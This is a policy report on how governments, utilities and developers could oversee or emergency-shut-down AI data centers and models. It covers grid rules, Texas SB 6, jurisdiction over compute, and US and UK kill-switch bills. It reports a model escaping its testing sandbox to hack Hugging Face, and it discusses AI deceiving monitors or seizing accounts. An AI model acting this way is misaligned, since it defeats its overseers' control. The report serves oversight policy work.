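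- Planners should find out how fast each site can reduce its demand, when it switches to its own generation, and whether it does training, inference or something else.
- Before a site opens, its transmission company should test it at full load and at no load where possible, with the computers installed and running.
- Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions to prevent emergencies.

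Companies had to report on what they were doing, but NERC couldn't penalize them for ignoring the advice. A phone line allows for a warning before a planned shutdown, but it is of limited use when load drops unexpectedly. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that unplanned drops happen within seconds, with little or no time to respond.

In July, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, took up NERC's plan for binding standards and set a December 31 deadline for the first group. NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) includes a draft on operational data and communications. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) reports that in August NERC split its proposed registration of data centers into one for owners and one for operators. The split matters at a site like Abilene, where several companies share control and a grid operator needs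 to know which one to call.

The reliability standards for large computing loads passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first group of standards sets no rule for how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate before it may disconnect from the grid. PJM expects national rules on this in 2027, and Texas has had its own since August.

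These rules are meant to keep data centers connected to the grid or to make their disconnections predictable, and none of them gives a grid operator a reason to care what the computers are running.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas went further in June 2025, with a law that Thomas and others call a "kill switch". The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* gives ERCOT, the state's grid operator, three ways to reduce the demand of large customers when electricity runs short:

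| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies | Can the site keep computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to use backup power or cut demand | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of the site's demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Yes, on its own generators |
| Compulsory curtailment | Most customers connected to high-voltage lines after 2025 | When utilities must cut off customers to save the grid | The law doesn't forbid it |
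| Paid reduction | Volunteers of 75 MW or more | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Yes, Utility Dive reports that switching to backup counts |

The compulsory measure is the closest to a real switch. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a procedure for cutting the customer's demand and any equipment needed to do so. It must coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities, and everything connected before 2026. The state's utility commission can also require data centers that plan to share a site with an existing power plant to reduce their demand during certain events.

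The law has two serious defects as a tool for an AI emergency. It is triggered by electricity shortages, but a dangerous AI system could appear when power is plentiful. More importantly, ERCOT only needs data centers to stop drawing power from the grid, so a data center can comply by switching to diesel and keep its AI systems running. The paid program is also unsuitable because it requires 24 hours' notice.

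A utility that can cut off a data center during a power shortage can physically do the same for another reason, and it will already have the procedure and a contact at the site. An AI emergency order could use both if another law authorized the order. But the order would have to require the site to stop computing and leave its generators off, which Senate Bill 6 does not do.

The law may also be weakening utilities' control over data centers. An article in Law360 predicts that it will push operators toward off-grid power, and Thomas suggests that it may have sped up private power plant construction in Texas. Neither has shown that the law is the cause, and long waits for a grid connection are reason enough to build a private plant.

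### What users lose

Stopping a training run has almost no effect on users at first, because nobody is using the model yet. Stopping a deployed model affects everyone who relies on it. Hospitals use language models to draft medical notes, banks use them in customer service and fraud detection, and government offices use them to process documents. Some of this work can wait a day, and some can be done by people again if the staff who used to do it are still there.

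Less targeted shutdown methods affect more bystanders. A developer can withdraw one model and send its users to an older one. A cloud company that blocks an account may take down everything the customer runs there. Cutting the power at Colossus 2 would affect SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic, even if only one of them had the problem. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia disrupted British banks, the British tax authority's website and many other services.

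An order to stop a model everywhere is more serious than closing one site, because other regions can take over most of a closed site's requests. A hospital could prepare for such an order by keeping another developer's model ready as a backup, but this fails if both developers have to stop at once, or if the backup's developer has no spare chips for a sudden rush of new customers.

Lost revenue is easier to estimate. Thomas puts the annual revenue of an AI data center at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. For a site of 1,000 MW:

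$10–12 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $1.1–1.4 million per hour

Stopping the site for an hour over a false alarm would cost its owners little compared with the tens of billions they spent on it. Harm to users is a better reason to hesitate. Nobody can estimate that harm in the middle of an emergency, so operators would need to know in advance which customers can't tolerate an interruption and where their requests could go instead.

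### Has anyone rehearsed it?

Axios reports alarms, pauses and tests of monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not mention a drill in which either company shut down a frontier model everywhere or turned off a data center. Companies may hold such drills without publicizing them.

The tests they have disclosed cover the first few minutes of an emergency. Anthropic's 40 simulated attacks showed how often its monitor notices sabotage, but not how long it would take to stop every copy of Claude, including those in Amazon's accounts, which Anthropic can't enter. The no-load test that NERC recommends is closer to a physical drill, but it is meant to check a new site's electrical behavior.

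Operators get far more practice at keeping computers running than at switching them off. In July 2026, data centers across Northern Virginia kept their computers on through the largest sudden disconnection in PJM's history. A useful shutdown drill would have to overcome the same backup power equipment. The operator could move one hall's users elsewhere, leave the generators ready to start as usual, and time how long it takes from the order until the last rack is off. The drill would also show whether night-shift staff know whose order to obey.

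### Electricity as a safety lever

Some people concerned with AI safety want governments to use the power supply more deliberately. Weights are easy to copy and smugglers can move chips, but a gigawatt site can't be moved, and it normally needs permission for its power supply before it opens. Governments already have engineers, inspectors and emergency procedures for electricity. Power cuts also fail for different reasons than software controls do, so a breaker that someone opens by hand may still work if an AI system has deceived its monitors or taken over its developer's accounts.

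Supporters would start by setting conditions on new grid connections. A developer that wanted several hundred megawatts would have to disclose who would use the site and whether they would train or run frontier models there. It would then have to show an inspector that it could shut down the site, including its backup power. Utilities already treat some computing differently based on its purpose. For example, Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, puts cryptocurrency mining of 50 kW or more in a separate rate category.

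One objection is that the power system is the wrong place for shutdown decisions. Utilities have no expertise in AI risk, and a mistaken or politically motivated order could cut off thousands of innocent users. A remote switch for a gigawatt of computing would also attract hackers and foreign governments. Supporters answer that an AI safety authority would make the decision and the utility would only carry it out. That would help with the lack of expertise, but the switch would be just as attractive a target.

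A second objection is that electricity is much less concentrated than chips. Anyone with gas and a turbine can generate it, so strict conditions on grid connections would give developers another reason to avoid the grid. The boom in on-site generation makes this the stronger objection. A requirement to prove that a site can shut down would therefore have to apply to every large AI data center, whatever its source of power. For sites with their own turbines, a government could add the requirement to the air permit, which most of them need anyway.

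Even a power switch that works perfectly stops only the computers connected to it. To stop a deployed model with copies in thirty cloud regions, thirty utilities would have to cut power at nearly the same time. The developer could stop the model with fewer phone calls and far less damage.

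## Which governments can oversee which data centers

A government that wants to know what a data center is doing, or to regulate it before anything goes wrong, needs authority over someone who controls it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of national control: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. Each level gives a government different powers, and at many sites different countries hold the three levels.

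### Territory, company and chips

A government has the strongest authority over data centers on its own territory. It can send inspectors, refuse permits for construction or power, and give orders to anyone on the premises, all without a foreign government's help.

Under international law, a state may regulate its own nationals, including corporations, wherever they act. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires American providers to hand over data under a valid warrant or court order even if they store it in another country. A government can also forbid its companies to serve certain customers. But it can't send inspectors to a foreign site unless the host state agrees.

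An exporting country has authority over chips mainly before delivery, when it can refuse a license or attach conditions to it. Once the chips are running, the country can punish a breach of those conditions or withhold the next shipment, but those chips normally keep working.

Few governments have authority over public cloud data centers with AI chips, and fewer have authority over ones equipped for training. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Hawkins and colleagues counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training. About 160 of the United Nations' 193 members therefore had none of this computing on their territory. The count covers nine public cloud companies with roughly 70 percent of the market, so it leaves out private sites such as Colossus 2.

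The list of governments is much shorter at the company level. The five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI computing are all American, and European providers such as OVHcloud matter mostly within Europe. At the chip level, the list is essentially the United States and China. Four of the five companies that design the chips behind most of the world's capacity are American, and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese.

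Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure the company level outside the United States. Among 775 foreign projects, American firms ran only 18 percent by number but 48 percent by investment. About 18 percent of the world's AI computing is outside both the United States and China. If American firms run 48 percent of that too, the US government has authority through territory or company over:

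72% + (18% × 48%) ≈ 81% of the world's AI computing

This figure is rough because the project data stop in late 2024 and 36 percent of the investment had no identified operator. Excluding that investment raises the American share of foreign projects to 75 percent and the total to about 86 percent. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because a company may resist an order and the host state may forbid the company to comply.

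### Four sites

| Site | Territory | Companies | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle, Crusoe, OpenAI (American) | American |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (Emirati), OpenAI and Oracle (American) | American, under export license |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Malaysia | DayOne (Singaporean), chip owner not public | Probably American |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei (Chinese) | Chinese |

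**Abilene.** All three levels are American here, but several authorities share them. The federal government can subpoena records from the companies and restrict exports of their products. Texas controls air permits, and its utility commission and grid operator control the terms of the power connection. The local utility knows how much electricity the site draws. None of them routinely checks what the chips are computing. NERC has advised grid planners to find out whether each site does training or inference, but this advice is not binding.

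California also has some authority over the same computing. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These duties fall on the developer, so they apply even though the chips are in Texas.

The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi and is to own its chips. Under the plan announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The Emirates can inspect or close the site. The United States can give orders to OpenAI and Oracle, but its most useful power is over the chips.

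In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The department's export control bureau monitors compliance. The detailed terms of such licenses are confidential, but a 2024 US program for preapproving foreign data centers gives an idea of what they can include. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security, identify their customers, file regular reports and admit US officials for on-site reviews. Conditions like these give the United States something close to a right to inspect data centers in another country, with that country's consent.

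If the 35,000 are single chips, they amount to about 88,000 H100e, roughly a third of what Epoch AI expected at the site by December 2026. The site is then supposed to grow eightfold by 2028, so G42 has a strong reason to keep to the conditions as long as it wants more American chips. Washington would lose much of this leverage if the expansion ended or another country could supply equally good chips.

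**Johor.** Since 2023, American rules have required a license to send the most advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. A Singaporean or Malaysian company can instead buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer, who uses them over the internet while they stay outside China. American rules generally allowed this as of April 2026, though a provider may need a license if it knows the customer is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

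Oversight of such a rental is split among four governments. Malaysia can inspect the building, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export advanced American chips, but the permit does not cover remote use. Singapore has authority over DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS. China can demand information from the Chinese customer. The United States has no direct authority over the building, its operator or the customer, but it can threaten to stop future chip sales. The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was meant to extend export controls to rentals.

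One advantage of rental for an overseer is that the provider can cut off a customer within minutes, which nobody can do with smuggled chips. But the provider has to know who the customer really is, and a shell company can hide that.

The territory, company and chips at **Horinger** are all Chinese. China's government can inspect the site and instruct Huawei, and under rules from 2023 it requires a security assessment before companies offer certain generative AI services to the public. Foreign governments have almost no power over the site. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. The United States can slow the site's growth by restricting exports of memory and chipmaking equipment, but that wouldn't show what the existing chips compute. Foreign inspectors could enter only under an agreement with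 China.

### American rules are voluntary, on paper

The United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

In practice, companies have had less choice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. Outsiders can't easily judge how it works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November,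 according to The Information.

Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up federal evaluations but no binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

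Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none was law as of December 4. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would come closest to overseeing what a data center is doing, because the developer's staff know which jobs are running and where. An inspector at the building would see the equipment but not what it was running.

### What the EU can ask about a model trained abroad

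The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet.

The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and document how much computing power it used for training. It must also protect the model and the model's "physical infrastructure" against attack. The Commission could therefore ask Anthropic how it secures computers in Indiana, though European inspectors have no right to enter the data center.

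Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All of this depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. The act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally in the United States, and some of the most capable models stay internal for months. A developer can also release a model elsewhere first. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

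### The British clause of October 2026

British oversight has relied on goodwill, because the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see the leading models it tests before release. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists. On October 12 the minister for AI told Parliament that the government had spent recent weeks in talks with the developers and the US government "to retain access" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the time. Narayan also said the government was considering stronger rules on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords.

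The bill already covered data centers. It treats them as essential services and includes their electricity, cooling and security systems, and it applies to a company that provides such services in the UK even if the company is established elsewhere, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. Its application to AI models was less clear. In August a member of the Lords, Baroness Kidron, proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots at all, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). (Another proposal on that list, for a power to shut down data centers, is separate from the government's later clause.)

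The government tabled its own amendment on October 19. By Smith's account, the new clause would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalize those that refuse. The government could regulate a model's developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data center uses the model. Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with probably a single day of debate, on October 26.

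The clause would not take effect by itself, because secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In a report published on November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt their deployment (*Guardrails for growth* (2026)). So five weeks after Narayan's statement, the institute's access still depended on voluntary cooperation.

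The same committee said most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction because they are headquartered in the United States and China. The clause is meant to cover them anyway, but the main penalty for a company with few British assets would be losing its British customers. That would also hurt Britain, because it has no frontier developer of its own. A threat to exclude a model that hospitals and banks already use is not very credible.

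### One dominant government

Concentration makes oversight easier in some respects. One legislature could set rules for most of the world's AI computing and for the companies that own it. The companies couldn't quickly move abroad to escape those rules, because a gigawatt site takes years to replace, grid connections are slow in most other countries, and the chips for a foreign site would probably need American approval. In this respect, the United States can regulate AI more easily than shipping, where owners can register their ships in another country.

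The US government could oversee these data centers, but as of December 2026 it has not required developers to report which models they are training at which sites. Concentration reduces the number of sites a government has to inspect, but the government still needs inspectors and the political will to send them. If the government with jurisdiction over most of the compute chooses not to regulate it, no other country can do so in its place.

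American decisions can cut off other countries' access to AI models or expose them to dangerous ones. Foreign governments had no say when Anthropic withdrew its models in June. They also could not have stopped the release of a model they considered dangerous if the US government had approved it. Britain has one of the best testing institutes in the world, but it still had to discuss its access with the US government.

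American control isn't complete either. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that the United States depends on chips and chipmaking equipment produced overseas. That dependence gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage. The United States also cannot oversee China's share of the computing without Beijing's consent. According to CNAS, 90 percent of the computing for frontier AI is in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover nearly all of it, with far fewer parties than most treaties need, though they have more reason to distrust each other than any other pair.

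### Sovereign compute

Many governments have responded by paying for AI computing at home. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, meaning projects that governments tie to national strategy and support with substantial public money. About 59 percent involve infrastructure, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

Disclosed investment is far less evenly spread across countries than the announcements are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for almost two-thirds of it, although the totals include both early plans and money already spent. By contrast, the University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared African computing center. At New Carlisle's cost of $38 million per megawatt, that would pay for roughly one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and its share of a building.

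About half of all projects also involve an American company. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and in four-fifths of those cases at least one partner is American. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "Sovereign AI Cloud", for example, keeps government data inside the emirate, but Oracle runs the cloud service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The Emirates gains territorial authority, while the United States keeps authority over Oracle and the chips.

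South Korea has gone further. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch and published its weights, so Korean organizations could keep running it if every American developer cut them off. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token, and the training text was about 10 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

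The South Korean consortium trained its model with a fifth of the compute the EU uses as its threshold for systemic risk, and about 1/250 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s, equivalent to about a thousandth of Colossus 2. South Korea controls this model but has none near the frontier, and it will need more American chips to get closer.

Critics doubt that stricter rules would fix this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) argues that a blanket European requirement would mostly hurt European users, who would lose access to the best models while American providers sold their scarce capacity elsewhere. It also disputes that a European headquarters protects data from foreign law. In *King v. OVH*, a Canadian production order targeted data that a French cloud company held in the EU. A company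 that does business in many countries can face orders from many governments, wherever it is based.

The cost argument is weaker against selective rules, because keeping a defense ministry's data off foreign clouds costs much less than keeping every European start-up off them. The text of the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers, with stricter European ownership and location requirements for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

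American companies now market AI packages as a way for countries to gain sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase local control over computing and data but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. A buyer should ask who can install software updates, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the system would keep running if the vendor left.

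Several researchers therefore recommend aiming for less than full independence. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes sovereignty as a spectrum and says countries don't have to choose between fully open and fully closed systems. Brookings (2026) proposes "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each layer, buys from several suppliers and insists on standards that let it switch between them. This is sensible for cloud services, where alternatives exist, but it does little for frontier chips, because a country that buys from both Nvidia and AMD still depends on American export policy.

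Domestic computing does help with oversight in a way that critics tend to overlook. A government with even one substantial site can train its own inspectors there, test models without asking a foreign company for computing time, and keep essential services running during a dispute. A small site is enough for most of this, but it gives the government no say over training runs in other countries.

### Data centers in orbit

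A data center on a satellite has no host state, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Each state must also authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. If several states take part in a launch, they agree on which one registers the object. An American company's satellite would therefore normally remain under American law, much as a ship remains under the law of its flag state.

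The first orbital systems were tiny. The American company Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. Six months earlier, a Chinese group had launched twelve satellites with a combined capacity of about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, equal to two or three H100s. A thousand times the capacity of both systems together would be about a quarter of a percent of Colossus 2's. But in January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

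A company that put data centers in orbit would still be subject to its own government, which licenses the launch and the radio links. Other governments could refuse to let the satellites communicate with ground stations on their territory. But inspectors could examine the hardware only before launch, and any later check would depend on data the operator sends down.

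## Laws for ordering an emergency shutdown

In 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed laws for shutting down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. The American bill targets companies that offer AI models, and the British proposal targets data centers. Neither had become law by early December. But in June the US government used an export law to take two models offline, and several older emergency laws might also apply to data centers.

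### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a company to shut down a model. The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

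- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The computing threshold is low by current standards. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in about 27 hours. The revenue condition therefore excludes more companies than the computing threshold does. However, revenue "from such technology" could mean revenue from one particular model. A new model would then be exempt until at least the January after its release, by which time its developer might have replaced it. The bill should specify that it means revenue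 from the whole class of expensive models, which is presumably what Congress intends.

The text applies the duties to anyone who operates a model and sells access to it, although Lieu's office describes them as falling on developers. That would probably include Amazon, which is useful because Amazon serves Claude from accounts that Anthropic can't access.

The Secretary could issue an order after finding that an AI system had done one of four things outside testing. The first is interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, and the second is concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The fourth is loss of control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. Its examples include an AI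 system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. Only the third category requires any harm, so the Secretary could act under the other three before harm occurred.

An order could require the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, or shut the model down completely. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do each. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

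After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and the company restore service after a false alarm. It also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where someone could steal or restart it. The bill has no rules for guarding the weights and no test that the model must pass before it runs again.

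A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These terms are harsh but sensible, because an order that lapsed when a company appealed would be useless in an emergency.

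A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to $2 million for other violations. By Thomas's revenue estimate, a 1,000 MW site earns about $27 million to $33 million a day, so a company could make more money by paying the maximum fine than by shutting down. The threat of a court order would be a stronger deterrent, because executives who defied the court could go to jail. The bill lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to intervene.

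### The two cases behind the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, gives two recent incidents as reasons for the bill. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking. The bill's text fits neither case well, although the office says the bill addresses the problems in both.

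The OpenAI incident began in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. The government could reply that the test ended when the model got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. The government's reading is more natural, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to happen in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would have some basis for its argument.

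OpenAI could also dispute that the model had an unintended goal. If the model broke into Hugging Face to do better on its test, it was arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by means OpenAI hadn't allowed. Congress could settle both questions by adding a sentence that counts any incident affecting computers outside the test.

By Lieu's account, the government acted against Anthropic's two models because of what they could do. The bill requires an incident, and a dangerous capability does not count as one. The Secretary of Homeland Security therefore could not have used the bill to order the models offline, and the Commerce Department would have had to use the export law again.

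### Who could ignore an American order

The bill covers only models that a company offers to others, so it leaves out models used only internally. This is a serious gap, because a model that helps with AI research may have access to its developer's code and computers. CISA could try to close the gap when it updates the bill's definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. But a court might not let an agency drop a condition that Congress wrote into the law.

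The bill also doesn't cover a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service itself. Companies that host the model for paying customers could be covered if they earned enough from it, but people running copies on their own machines would not be.

The bill also places no duties on data center operators or utilities. At Stargate Abilene, the Secretary could give an order to OpenAI but not to Crusoe or the local utility. Oracle would be covered only if it sold access to a qualifying model itself, and renting out chips doesn't count. An order to OpenAI is enough as long as the company's own controls work. But if an AI system had taken over OpenAI's accounts, or if the company refused to act, the government would need the building operator's help and could not demand it under this bill.

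The bill went to a committee, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described it in September as still at a very early stage. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Lieu and Moran would then have to reintroduce it.

### The British amendment, NC12

The proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it runs. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, and 11 other MPs from several parties signed it.

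The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data center had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act before any of this harm happened, but only if the computer system had already been compromised. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon without compromising any computer system would not trigger the power.

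NC12 would require more preparation than the American bill. Data centers that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel to the government, and hold regular emergency exercises of a kind that no AI company has publicly described. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

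Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offense or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. The clause doesn't say outright that disobeying the shutdown order is an offense, so ministers would have to add that in the regulations.

An operator could challenge such enforcement in the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the measures and order compensation. The American bill offers no compensation. NC12 has no separate appeal against the original shutdown order, although an operator could presumably seek ordinary judicial review. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days.

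An AI system can trigger the power in NC12 only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, can use the system. This excludes systems still in training and those that developers keep to themselves, a gap much like the one in the American proposal. Supporters have overstated what NC12 would do. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

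### "Cannot simply turn AI off"

The House of Commons debated NC12 on June 16 with many other amendments but did not vote on it. MPs voted on three others and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The one closest to AI policy, a proposal for a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255.

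Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure. Peers considered the bill in early September in Grand Committee, where they cannot hold votes.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea that month. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

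Miotti answers that a country that can't "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil is not truly sovereign. This is a good reply for one kind of emergency, an attack run from a domestic data center. If attackers were using AI in a data center near London to disable hospitals, a shutdown order to that data center could stop the attack, or at least force the attackers to move, even if other copies of the model existed in Virginia.

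The government is right about widely deployed models. Britain probably hosts only a small share of any such model's copies, and if those were shut down, servers abroad would take over their requests. NC12 includes no power to block British users from reaching those servers, and the Cabinet Office said that even blocking access would be insufficient.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) says in its headline that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A business that runs on one American model would lose its service in a shutdown, whether the British or American government ordered it.

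Campaigners have also tried to address the "elsewhere" part of the government's objection. On September 8, Sobel presented a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, as a first step toward international rules. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The government's objection would lose most of its force if enough countries with large data centers passed such bans, but a ban in Britain alone would barely affect it.

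The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The two Houses normally deal only with their remaining disagreements at this stage, so there is almost no chance of adding NC12. According to Smith, the government's own October clause is about inspection and testing.

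Britain may already have some of the legal authority that NC12's supporters want. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and these can prohibit activities or take over property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. No government has used these powers, and a court might question their use against a data center. Even if the powers worked, they would not provide the shutdown equipment, secure channels or practiced staff that NC12 would require beforehand.

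### How export controls took two models offline

The Commerce Department did not need any of these proposals to act against Anthropic on June 12. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. On June 16, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the US decision "to withdraw foreign nationals’ access" to Fable 5 as a warning about relying on American technology. Her speech is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

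Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, so the effect was much broader than that description suggests. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were American. The models returned after 19 days.

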